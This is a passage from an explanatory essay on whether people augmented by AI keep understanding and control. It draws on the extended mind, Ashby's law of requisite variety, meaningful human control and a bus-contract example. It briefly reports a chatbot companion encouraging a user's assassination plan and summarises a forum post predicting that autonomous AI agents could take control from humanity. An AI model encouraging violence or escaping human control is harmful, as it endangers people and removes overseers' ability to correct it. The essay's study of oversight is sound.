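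A defender of the extended mind could reply that Inga also endorses her memories automatically, and that nobody thinks this stops her from exercising judgment. People have to take some things for granted in order to judge anything. The official, for example, uses her memory of who ran the buses last year without verifying it. But she still has to weigh that fact herself, whereas a recommendation is the result of weighing, and if she endorses it automatically, she has nothing left to judge. The conflict is therefore mild for tools that supply facts such as addresses, but severe for tools that supply conclusions.

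Otto can also trust the page today because he thought about the entry when he wrote it. This earlier endorsement is the fourth feature, which Clark and Chalmers were prepared to give up, but it may matter more for judgment than the other three. The official is seeing the sentences in the assistant's draft for the first time, and if she endorses them automatically, nobody has ever endorsed them on reflection. She may have tested the assistant on old contracts and found it reliable. That is a kind of judgment and a fair reason to rely on it for similar contracts, but it gives her little reason to trust the assistant on an unusual annex in this year's bids.

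Perhaps she could trust the assistant by default and check it now and then. In *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems*, Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues (2026) adapt the 1998 conditions to AI. They count an AI as a cognitive partner if, among other things, people accept its output as credible but remain ready to override it, much as they trust their memories and occasionally check them. How well this works depends on what she checks. Suppose the assistant's drafts contain 200 factual statements a month, of which six are wrong. If she checks 20 at random each month, she can expect to find about one error every seven weeks and miss more than five a month. To do better, she has to choose statements that look wrong, which requires already knowing a good deal about bus contracts. Ayodele and colleagues likewise hold that working well with AI typically depends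 on being able to do the corresponding thinking alone.

A simpler way out is for the official not to want the assistant to be part of her mind. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, treats integration with a tool as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how accessible the tool is and how much its user trusts it. These can vary separately, so the official could have an assistant that is always open and draws on all her files, but that she never trusts automatically. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, it would then be a doubtful candidate for part of her mind. She would lose nothing by that, since the assistant could still be useful to her, as her colleague in the legal department is, without being part of her mind.

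*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues instead that designers should model AI as a component of the user's own cognition, and that safety has to come from regulating the two together rather than constraining the AI from outside. The safeguards it suggests include demanding justifications, signaling uncertainty and using diverse sources, and it stresses remembering where a claim came from. These precautions are sensible, but they work by keeping the AI's contribution distinct from the person's own, which fits poorly with calling the AI part of the self.

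Automatic trust also gives power to anyone who can alter the tool. The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises this danger as an objection to comparing tools with brains too readily. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone else had put in his notebook, but either way he would walk to the wrong street. Otto keeps his notebook in his pocket, which makes it harder to tamper with. The official's assistant probably runs on a company's computers, and the company could change how it weighs price against punctuality overnight without her noticing.

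A chatbot can also lead someone astray without any tampering. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told a chatbot companion about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it encouraged him. Unlike a notebook, which would have given him back only his own words, the chatbot added what seemed like another person's agreement, although it had no independent grounds for agreeing.

### What someone who understands can do

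Understanding is easier to test by what a person can do than by where the information is. Someone who understands a solution can explain it, predict its result in a new case, adapt it when circumstances change, and spot its faults. A person may be able to do only some of these things, so understanding comes in degrees.

The navigators' three-minute rule is a good small test of understanding. At three-minute intervals, a navigator who has only memorized the rule gets the same results as one who knows why it works. But if the interval becomes six minutes and the ship covers 3,000 yards, the first navigator will drop the last two digits as usual and get 30 knots, while the second will see that the answer needs halving, to 15.

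The official could test herself in a similar way. Before asking the assistant, she could try to say whether the third company would have won if it had cut its price by $50,000, or what should happen to the recommendation if the town closed a school. Repeating the assistant's explanation is weaker evidence of understanding, because she may only be remembering its words. Ayodele and colleagues count explaining as understanding when people can put an idea in their own words and produce new examples. They add that people working with AI also have to tell real insight from imitation, both in the AI's output and in themselves. They call the failure to acquire the underlying ability "fluent incompetence".

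The educational psychologist Gavriel Salomon and colleagues distinguished effects with a tool, meaning what a person can achieve while using it, from effects of a tool, meaning the changes that stay with the person afterwards. The official's better recommendation is an effect with the assistant. If she can now read a penalty clause that she wouldn't have understood last year, that is an effect of the assistant. Effects of a tool can also be losses. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction to design tests in which job candidates work with an AI but show their own understanding with it switched off.

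A person can also gain a great deal of understanding without finding a solution. The mathematician Tim Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls that he started by looking at the gaps between successive cubes, though he warns that he is partly reconstructing the story. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 have gaps of 1, 7, 19 and 37. The gaps between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the gaps between those are always 6. He went on to find that repeating this process with higher powers also leads to a constant, which is 2 × 3 × 4 for fourth powers and 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 for fifth powers. He made no progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. If a machine had given him the proof, he would have had the theorem but might never have looked at the gaps.

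### A counterexample that anyone can check

Mathematics is useful for studying the difference between solving and understanding, because there is seldom much doubt about whether a solution is right. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

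The conjecture is about rules that turn a few numbers into equally many new ones by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Suppose such a rule never gives the same output for two different inputs that are close together. The conjecture held that it then never gives the same output for any two different inputs, however far apart, and that a rule of the same kind can undo it. With one number this is easy to prove, and with two nobody knows. With three it is false, and the counterexample turns the numbers x, y and z into

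(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant, a quantity found by a standard calculation, is −2 for every input, which guarantees that nearby inputs have different outputs. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). The last line of the rule is the quickest to check. For the second input, it gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. A reader who checks the rest can be certain that the conjecture is false but still won't understand why.

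The day after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao posted an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog, What's new. He remarks that the formulas look like a massive miracle. Formulas like these would ordinarily give a Jacobian determinant with more than a thousand varying terms, but here all of these terms cancel. Other mathematicians had already found a geometric reason for the cancellation, and Tao rewrote their explanation as an exercise for himself, trying to make as few steps as possible seem miraculous.

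The idea at the center of it is school algebra. The expression t³ − t is the product of t, t − 1 and t + 1, so there are three ways to write it as a linear expression times a quadratic one:

t³ − t = t(t² − 1) = (t − 1)(t² + t) = (t + 1)(t² − t)

The counterexample is this kind of multiplication in disguise. Its input is a pair of factors and its output is their product. Given only the product, nobody can tell which of the three pairs it came from, which is why three inputs share an output. But someone who already knows roughly what the linear factor was can tell, because a factor close to t cannot have been t − 1. That is why nearby inputs never share one. (An extra condition keeps the linear factor from having a root in common with the quadratic, which would spoil this, and rules out trivial changes such as doubling one factor and halving the other.)

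The pairs of factors form a curved four-dimensional space, but the conjecture is about ordinary space, where coordinates can take any value. In the last step, Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of the curved space. There are three types of slice, and for one of them the pairs match ordinary three-dimensional space exactly. He proves this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

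Unlike someone who only checked the numbers, someone who has followed the argument can explain why there are three inputs, predict that a typical output will also come from three, and spot the fault in a variant that drops the condition about shared roots. They may still be unable to say why one type of slice works. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, 2026) approaches the formulas differently and also gives a partial explanation. It accounts for which products of x, y and z appear, but not for the numbers in front of them.

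So the solution came first, and people built most of the understanding afterwards. They could use AI for that too. Tao says he discussed the problem with a chatbot and had it confirm several of the calculations, and he still ended up with an argument he could write out line by line.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge's next announcement will take longer to understand. On 20 November 2026 he released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people have written in total. The ordinary-language versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge did not publish them.

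A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) matches their checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves that statement and not another, and whether it could be exploiting a bug in the checker. In *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证*, the Chinese science news site 科学网 (2026) reports that dozens of researchers ran the code separately and that several independently written checkers accepted the result.

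This is a far better check than asking a second language model to review the first. How plausible a step looks has no effect on whether a proof checker accepts it, so the checker does not tend to miss the same errors as the model. But it cannot settle Buzzard's first question. Long before there was a proof, specialists in Lean and in number theory had repeatedly checked the library's definition of the hypothesis, which they could do only because they understood what the hypothesis is about. Trusting the result required people to understand the hypothesis, but not the proof.

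Very few people can explain the proof, and perhaps nobody can explain all of it. Alpöge guided Claude through months of work and presumably understands parts of it. 科学网 reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was inclined to think the proof was right but said its ideas would take time to understand. In Giere's terms, mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, and this knowledge is in people and not in the code. They rely on the checking, much as an astronomer relies on somebody else's detector, although an engineer can usually explain the detector.

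Maynard and Tao had already warned about this problem in September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they and 23 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, declared that the race to solve famous problems with AI was harming their subject. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. If a solution no longer provides those ideas in a form people can use, counting solutions no longer measures progress. They also worry about students, who build skill by working on problems that AI may soon solve first.

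Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medalists in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that understanding has always been selective. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested, and the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen sees a theorem that a machine has proved and checked as one more result to build on. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, agrees with the medalists about understanding but complains that their own institutions have rewarded output for decades.

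Nguyen is right that mathematicians can use the result without understanding the proof. Someone whose argument begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" can now delete the "if" without reading a line of Lean. The comparison with the finite simple groups is less convincing. People wrote that proof, so each part once had someone who understood it and could answer questions. Understanding only part of a proof is less worrying when other people understand the rest. There may be a good deal of the Riemann proof that nobody understands, at least until mathematicians have done for those 17 million lines what they did in a day for three formulas. Nguyen thinks this work may take "a village", and that having to choose what is worth understanding could be good for mathematics.

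### Programs that nobody has a theory of

*25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) extends the medalists' argument to software development. Programmers had a version of it long before AI. In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program's theory is held by its programmers. By theory he meant roughly the understanding that lets someone explain why the program is the way it is and change it sensibly when the world changes. The code and its documentation do not contain all of that understanding, so a team that leaves takes some of it along.

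Suppose the new contract fines the bus company $200 for every bus that reaches a school more than ten minutes late, after the first two each month. The official asks her assistant for a program that calculates the fines from the buses' GPS data. It writes one in a few minutes. She tries it on a month with nine late buses, gets seven fines totaling $1,400, and starts using it.

Some months later 13 buses are late, but the trackers on four of them were broken that day. When a tracker sends nothing, the program fills in the scheduled arrival time, so it again counts nine late buses and charges $1,400. The contract would have allowed 11 fines, or $2,200. The program didn't crash or add wrongly. It may be doing the right thing, since the town might not want to fine a company without evidence. But the company might also have learned by now that a broken tracker saves it money.

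A human programmer would probably have had to decide how to handle missing data, and might have asked the official. Years later, someone could ask the programmer why the rule was there. In this case, no person may ever have had a reason for it. Naur worried that a program's theory disappears when its programmers leave, but nobody may ever have had a theory of this program. The official can ask the assistant for a reason now, but as with the draft recommendation, its answer may not describe what happened.

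Machine checking helps less here than it did with the Riemann hypothesis. A checker could prove that the program meets a written specification, but the transport office has never written down what should happen when a tracker fails, whereas mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis says. Before the office can specify that case, someone has to notice it, which understanding the program would have made possible.

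The official does not need to understand the whole program. It also relies on other people's code for reading dates and files, and like Nguyen's mathematicians, she can leave that code alone. But she does need a theory of the few lines that decide who pays. She could get one by going through them with the colleague who handles the invoices, asking at each rule what the town would want and changing any rule that neither of them can justify. For a program this small, that might take an afternoon, and it is best done while they still remember what they wanted from the contract.

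## What does it take for the person to be in control?

Once the official and her colleague have gone through those few lines, they understand how the program decides who pays, but they may still be unable to change it, for instance if only the software supplier can edit the code. Before that afternoon, the official could have switched the program off whenever she liked without knowing how it treated a broken tracker. Researchers who study accidents, information, moral responsibility and AI use give different accounts of what control consists of, if it isn't understanding.

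### Joint cognitive systems

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded cognitive systems engineering in the early 1980s, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Safety theories at the time could not explain how the operators had become confused about what was happening inside the plant. Hollnagel and Woods proposed treating people and their machines as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that does cognitive work, much as Hutchins treated a cockpit and its crew. They wanted to know how such a unit keeps control when its work gets complicated.

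*Modelagem da acao humana*, a set of Brazilian course slides, summarizes Hollnagel's four modes of control, which differ in how people choose their next action. In scrambled control, the choice is practically random. In opportunistic control, it depends on whatever stands out most at the moment. In tactical control, people more or less follow a known procedure, and in strategic control, they look further ahead and keep their main goals in view. An hour before her deadline, the bus official might be in scrambled control, pasting one request after another into the assistant to see what comes back. In opportunistic control, she would pursue whatever the last draft mentioned. In tactical control, she would work through the office's scoring sheet, and in strategic control, she would also ask whether this year's choice might leave the town with only one bidder in three years.

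In *Testing Hollnagels Contextual Control Model*, Stanton and colleagues put teams in charge of a simulated energy distribution system. They could reliably sort the teams' behavior into Hollnagel's four modes, and the teams moved through the modes in the order he had predicted, from strategic down to scrambled or back up. Palmqvist, Bergström and Henriqson turned the modes into a scoring protocol that uses observation and questionnaires to describe a team's control in each interval of time, instead of grading its members' behavior as good or bad.

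But a mode describes the whole team. The official and her assistant might be in strategic control because the assistant brought up the future bidders and she agreed that they sounded important. The pair would then have a lot of control over the task, though she herself might have very little. The Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg helped develop, comes closer to addressing who has control, because it describes episodes in which control may pass between people and machines. Describing such an episode still requires a way to tell who has control at a given moment.

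### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby approached control through a game. A player called D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. A second player, R, for regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | Column α | Column β | Column γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | a | c |
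| Row 2 | a | c | b |
| Row 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants the outcome to be *a*, R answers row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ, and gets *a* every time. R could force *b* or *c* just as easily. But suppose the table had nine rows and still only three columns, and no outcome appeared twice in the same column. Each outcome would then appear at most three times, so R could get it in at most three of the nine rows and could not reduce the number of different outcomes below three. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the minimum number of different outcomes is *r*/*c*.

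The general law replaces these counts with entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Finding out which of two equally likely things has happened takes one bit, four take two bits, and eight take three. The law is

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

where H(D) is the uncertainty about which disturbance will occur, H(R) is the uncertainty about which response the regulator will make, and H(E) is the uncertainty that remains in the outcome. If eight equally likely things can go wrong and the regulator has two responses, at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of uncertainty remain, as much as with four equally likely outcomes.

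The proof is short. Write H(E|R) for the uncertainty left in the outcome once the response is known. The ban on repeats within a column becomes the assumption that, for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). Then

H(D) ≤ H(D, R) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) = H(R, E) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The first step in the chain holds because two things together are at least as uncertain as either one alone. The middle step uses the assumption. The last step holds because the uncertainty of two things together is at most the sum of their separate uncertainties. Subtracting H(R) from both ends gives the law.

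A regulator also has to know which response to choose. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, Heylighen and Joslyn account for this by adding a term, H(R|D), to the right-hand side, which measures how unpredictable the response is to someone who knows the disturbance. An official who approves or rejects drafts by tossing a coin has one bit of variety, but reading the drafts doesn't help anyone predict her answers, so H(R|D) is also one bit. The two terms cancel, and she removes no uncertainty.

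The law fails when its assumption is false, as one of Ashby's own exercises shows. A butler expects one of three guests. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar has whisky, gin and sherry. The law seems to require three drinks, but the butler can please all three guests with two because sherry suits both men. In a table of guests and drinks, "pleased" would appear twice in the sherry column, which the assumption rules out. The general version of the law therefore subtracts a further term, K, for variety in the disturbances that doesn't affect the outcome. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment in only two ways, by speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

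Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, concludes that Ashby's principle is a limited tautology and not a general law, and that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good ways of controlling something. Ashby would have conceded part of this, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and is about how a table can be arranged. In any particular case, one has to establish whether the table has repeats.

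When a person supervises an AI, their control often depends on what happens when they reject its work. Suppose an AI assistant drafts a contract for a town, and the draft can go wrong in eight ways, each of which needs its own correction. An official who can only approve or reject the draft cannot make those corrections. But if the town simply extends last year's contract when a draft is rejected, then rejection deals with all eight faults. A stop button can therefore protect against many dangers, provided that stopping is safe and the person can tell when to press it, but it does not help the town get a better contract.

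Ashby also adds a controller, C, who tells the regulator, R, which outcome to aim for. If R is a perfect regulator and obeys, C has complete control over the outcome without ever responding to a disturbance. This is roughly what people hope for from augmentation. The official asks for a timetable on which no child rides for more than 40 minutes, and the assistant reroutes the buses around every closed road. Her control depends on whether the assistant pursues her target and whether the target captures what she wants. Ashby remarked that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of regulation, "amounted to just 1 man-power". One person can take in and give out only so much information, so a ruler who does more than that relies on subordinates and has to worry about what they are aiming at.

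### Sixteen plans and a weak bridge

Bits can also measure how much of a choice each party makes. Suppose the assistant draws up 16 plans for the school buses, and each is equally likely to become the final choice. Choosing one takes 4 bits, because four yes-or-no answers can single out one plan in 16. The assistant shows four of the plans to the official, and she picks one. The assistant supplies 2 bits by narrowing 16 plans to four, and she supplies the other 2 by choosing among those four. If it showed her only one plan to approve or reject, she would supply 1 bit if she were equally likely to do either, and less otherwise.

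The person and the assistant can supply equal shares of the bits and still have very unequal control. Suppose the 16 plans combine four companies with four timetables. The assistant narrows them to four and she picks one, so each supplies 2 bits. If the assistant shows her one company's four timetables, it has chosen the company and she chooses only the timetable. If it shows her one timetable from each company, she chooses the company.

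The shares also depend on which plans one counts as options. If 1,024 plans were possible before the assistant generated its 16, the whole choice takes 10 bits. The assistant supplied 8 of those, so the official's share falls from a half to a fifth, although neither has done anything differently.

Counting bits is least reliable for rare decisions. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 changes of route a year and the official vetoes 1 percent of them. On average, each of her decisions carries

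−0.01 × log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

or about 81 bits over the year. Yet one of her ten vetoes may have kept a full bus off a bridge that could not carry it. Someone who tossed a coin over every proposal would supply 1,000 bits and quite possibly send the bus across. Heylighen and Joslyn's extra term takes care of the coin, because the coin's answers have nothing to do with the proposals. But no term takes care of the bridge. Entropy depends on how probable the outcomes are, and is the same whether the rare one is a late bus or a drowned one.

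Even a count of zero is ambiguous. An official who has approved every route so far has supplied no bits, but the record doesn't show whether she would approve anything or would have refused to send the bus over the bridge if the assistant had ever proposed it.

### Tracking and tracing

We can tell those two officials apart only by knowing what they would have done in other circumstances. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) makes this kind of question central. The paper is mainly about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. A human's presence is not enough, since the human's job may be to push a button by reflex when a light comes on.

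Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees every reason to go out and help a stranger, but can't, doesn't meet the first requirement. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but doesn't meet the second, because somebody else installed the process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines as part of the process, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control.

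One condition for control is called tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that its behavior would change if either did. For example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the program had learned to detect the snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an assistant that has picked a good bus company four years in a row may have been responding to the quality of the service or to the length of the bid.

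The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the assistant's engineers know it sometimes skips annexes, but assume officials will check. The official knows she will have to answer for the contract, but believes the assistant reads everything. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but neither has all of it alone, so on this account the assistant is not under meaningful human control.

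The account requires a lot of understanding, but not necessarily from the operator. The system may track the reasons of a designer or a legislator, and its actions may trace back to someone other than the operator. A driverless vehicle that cannot cope with cyclists could be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. That makes sense if the worry is that nobody will be responsible for an accident. It is less reassuring for the official, because the assistant could meet both conditions by following the priorities of the company that built it. Control in this sense also doesn't make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon and gets what he wanted from it has it under meaningful human control.

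Anyone who applies the tracking condition must also decide which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio set out to make the condition more specific for cars that can switch between human and automated driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot.

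### Execution and governance

In *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) separates execution from governance. Governance covers the goal, the standards, the next step, the stopping point and the final judgment. Either execution or governance can move to the AI without the other. An official could have the assistant read the bids, do the sums and write the report, while she decides what counts as good service and when she has seen enough evidence. Another official could do more of the work but have less control over it, if she typed every figure into a spreadsheet herself under headings that the assistant suggested.

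Ru points out that a final click by a human does not prove that the human governed the task. This is a problem for laws that require human oversight, because a click is so easy to record as evidence of oversight. When the AI writes a draft and a person reads and submits it, she may have judged the draft by her own standards or adopted the AI's. The official's forty minutes on the bus contract divide up as follows.

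| Part of governance | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | She asked for a comparison of the four bids | The official |
| Standards | The assistant chose the columns, with none for disabled pupils | Mostly the assistant |
| Next step | She asked for a new safety paragraph and a page on penalties | The official |
| Stopping point | She stopped when the draft seemed good enough | The official |
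| Final judgment | She signed the assistant's recommendation | Unclear |

To measure governance properly, researchers would need evidence on each row. Ru warns that the number of exchanges with the AI can't replace that evidence, and that logs show only what people did. People may accept an answer because they trust the AI, are in a hurry, have checked the answer, or had already reached the same view. Researchers therefore also need to ask people to think aloud, report how confident they are, or watch a recording of their screen afterwards and explain what they did.

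Some of this work has begun. Ru reports that Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed people three times and could distinguish dependent from autonomous ways of handing thinking to AI, though they relied on self-reports. Zhong and Zhu (2026) used screen recordings and eye tracking to analyze how 150 undergraduates programmed, and found modes that relied on AI, did without it or mixed the two. These measures are more objective, but they seem closer to measuring execution, since a student in the AI-reliant group might have been firmly in charge of what the program was for. No data support Ru's own framework yet, and Ru says it should be cut back or revised if researchers cannot reliably tell its categories apart, or if the categories predict nothing beyond what the amount of AI use already predicts.

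### A counterfactual test

The last row of the table is unclear. The official signed a recommendation for the second-cheapest company, but whether this was her judgment depends on what she would have done with a worse recommendation and what would have happened if she had refused.

The definition of human judgment gives a test for control, which is whether the result would have changed if the person had judged differently, on grounds they understand. The result must depend on the person's answer because, by Ashby's law, someone whose answer makes no difference selects nothing. The tracking condition adds that the answer must depend on reasons, since otherwise a coin flip could replace it.

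It helps to write this in two steps. Let *g* be the grounds she considers, such as prices and late buses, and let *x* be everything else that affects the result, including the assistant's draft. Then

judgment = J(*g*)

result = F(judgment, *x*)

She passes if a relevant change in *g* would have changed her judgment, and if a change in her judgment, with *x* held fixed, would have changed the result. An official who signs whatever she is given fails because her judgment does not depend on any grounds, even though she could have stopped the contract by refusing to sign. An official also fails if she studies the bids for a week but sends her conclusions to a committee that always adopts the assistant's ranking, because the result does not depend on her judgment.

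An office could test whether her judgment depends on the bids by giving her a practice file in which the favored company has three times as many late buses and the draft still recommends it. If she signs, she is probably relying on the recommendation instead of the bids. The trick with the husky in the snow works on people too. If she rejects the same recommendation once somebody has rewritten it in clumsy prose, she was responding to how well it was written. To see whether the result depends on her, the office could look up what happened when she objected. Suppose she objected to 20 drafts last year, and the town's decision changed in 14 cases. In the other six, the assistant reworded its reasons and the same conclusion went ahead. Those six deserve a closer look, because she may have been persuaded or merely worn down.

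An official can pass this test without ever disagreeing with the assistant. If she approves 200 sound drafts in a row but would have refused an unsound one, all 200 approvals depended on her judgment. The veto at the bridge also passes, even at 0.08 bits per decision. The test gives a sensible result for the 16 plans too, if we apply it to each part of the choice. When the assistant shows her four timetables from one company, her judgment can change which timetable is chosen but not which company.

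### Backups, and judgments that the AI has shaped

People can fail the test even when they are clearly exercising judgment. Suppose two officials both veto the route over the weak bridge, and either veto alone is enough to stop the bus. If one official had judged differently, the other would still have stopped it, so by the test neither veto made a difference. We can fix this by asking what would have happened if both had judged differently.

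A harder case is one in which the official's decision makes no difference to the result. Suppose she weighs a contract carefully and approves it, unaware that the software would have awarded it at midnight whatever she decided. Fischer and Ravizza would still hold her responsible. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain, their theory uses alternative scenarios only to find out how the actual process works, and does not require that the person could have brought those scenarios about. So she may deserve praise or blame for approving the contract, but she did not control whether the company got it. If every official in a town were in her position, nobody would be in charge, even though many people would be responsible for their decisions. She should therefore fail the test when its purpose is to keep humans in control of AI.

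It far too easily counts a person as in control when the AI has shaped her judgment. The official wrote "reliable", and the assistant turned this into "few late arrivals". She understands late arrivals, and if the second-cheapest company had been late more often, she would have rejected it and the town would have hired somebody else, so she meets every condition. But if the assistant had turned "reliable" into "never cancels a route", she might have chosen the third company and been just as sure of her reasons. The assistant's choice of words determined her judgment and, through it, the result.

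Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the person's own addresses cases like this by excluding decisions that result from manipulation, subliminal persuasion or strong nudging. It is hard to say whether an assistant's rewording belongs with these. Colleagues, training and last year's report have all shaped what the official means by "reliable", and nobody concludes that she has no judgment of her own. It seems to matter whether she could have noticed the change and turned it down. A colleague who said "by reliable you mean punctual, I suppose" would have given her a much more obvious chance to do so than a table that arrives with the column already in place.

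One can extend the test to detect the influence by keeping the bids the same and changing the assistant's wording. If officials who receive a table of late arrivals mostly choose one company, and officials who receive a table of canceled routes mostly choose another, the wording is substantially influencing the decision. This requires several officials, so for a single case Ru suggests recording how a person defines the problem before and after the AI contributes. If the official had first written that a reliable company is one whose buses always turn up, it would be easy to see that she was later judging the companies by a different standard.

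## Can a person augmented by AI remain the only one steering?

If the official writes down her standards in advance, she can see when the assistant has shifted them, but this does not stop it from influencing her. Drawing on a hope much older than language models, a group of AI safety researchers proposed in 2023 to remove that influence by working with models that have no goals and leaving the choice of direction entirely to the person.

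### Licklider and Engelbart

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tracked his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to make six sets of speech measurements comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed giving this preparation to a computer. People would govern the process by setting the goals, choosing the criteria, judging the results and handling very unlikely situations, while the machine did the routine work in between.

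He admitted that his choice of what to attempt had depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on which clerical work was feasible. Slow calculation had been shaping his research without anyone intending it. He also did not expect the partnership to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines would eventually do most thinking better. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He reckoned that this left about 15 years to use the partnership, but said it might be 10 or 500.

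Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave augmentation its name. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defines it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and solve it. A year earlier, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he had proposed improving a trained person together with their language, tools and methods. He imagined a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts when the writer ran a stylus over them. Because rearranging text would be easy, people could write down thoughts in any order and sort them out later. A small change in a tool would therefore change how they composed and perhaps what they could think through.

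Writing a memo in this system takes capabilities such as planning, composing and copying, plus what Engelbart calls an executive capability, which calls up each of the others at the right time. The executive capability draws on strategy and learned method, but also on habit and prejudice. Engelbart did not need to ask whether it might move into the tool, because his writing machine, unlike a language model, could not choose the next step.

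### The cyborgism proposal

*Cyborgism* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts with language models as they are before companies turn them into assistants. Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Given the start of a document, the model generates a plausible continuation, whether the document is a contract, a ghost story or a student's wrong answer to a sum. The post calls such a model a simulator and contrasts it with an agent, which selects actions to achieve goals.

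Base models make poor research assistants because they lose track of the task, drift away from reality and produce something different on every attempt. Companies treat these traits as faults to fix. The post argues that each fix supplies a missing piece of an autonomous agent, and predicts that such agents will eventually take control from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. It proposes using AI to speed up AI safety research without also speeding up the arrival of those agents. The faults would stay in place, and a person would supply the goals, the memory of what the work is for and the contact with reality.

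Some of the model's faults then become useful. If someone reads 20 continuations and keeps one, it hardly matters that the other 19 are bad, and a model whose output varies a lot is more likely to produce a very good one. A model that starts afresh every time also cannot carry over a line of thought that its user has been stuck in all week.

The post's claim about control depends on how preferences steer thinking. A single thought prompted by a preference has little effect, but preferences nudge thinking in the same direction again and again, and the nudges add up. A base model only predicts how a text would continue, so it has no reason to make a prediction less accurate to bring about a particular ending. When a person works with such a model, only the person's nudges add up. According to the post, the person is then in control because "the human is the only one steering", and not merely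 because they are more powerful than the model.

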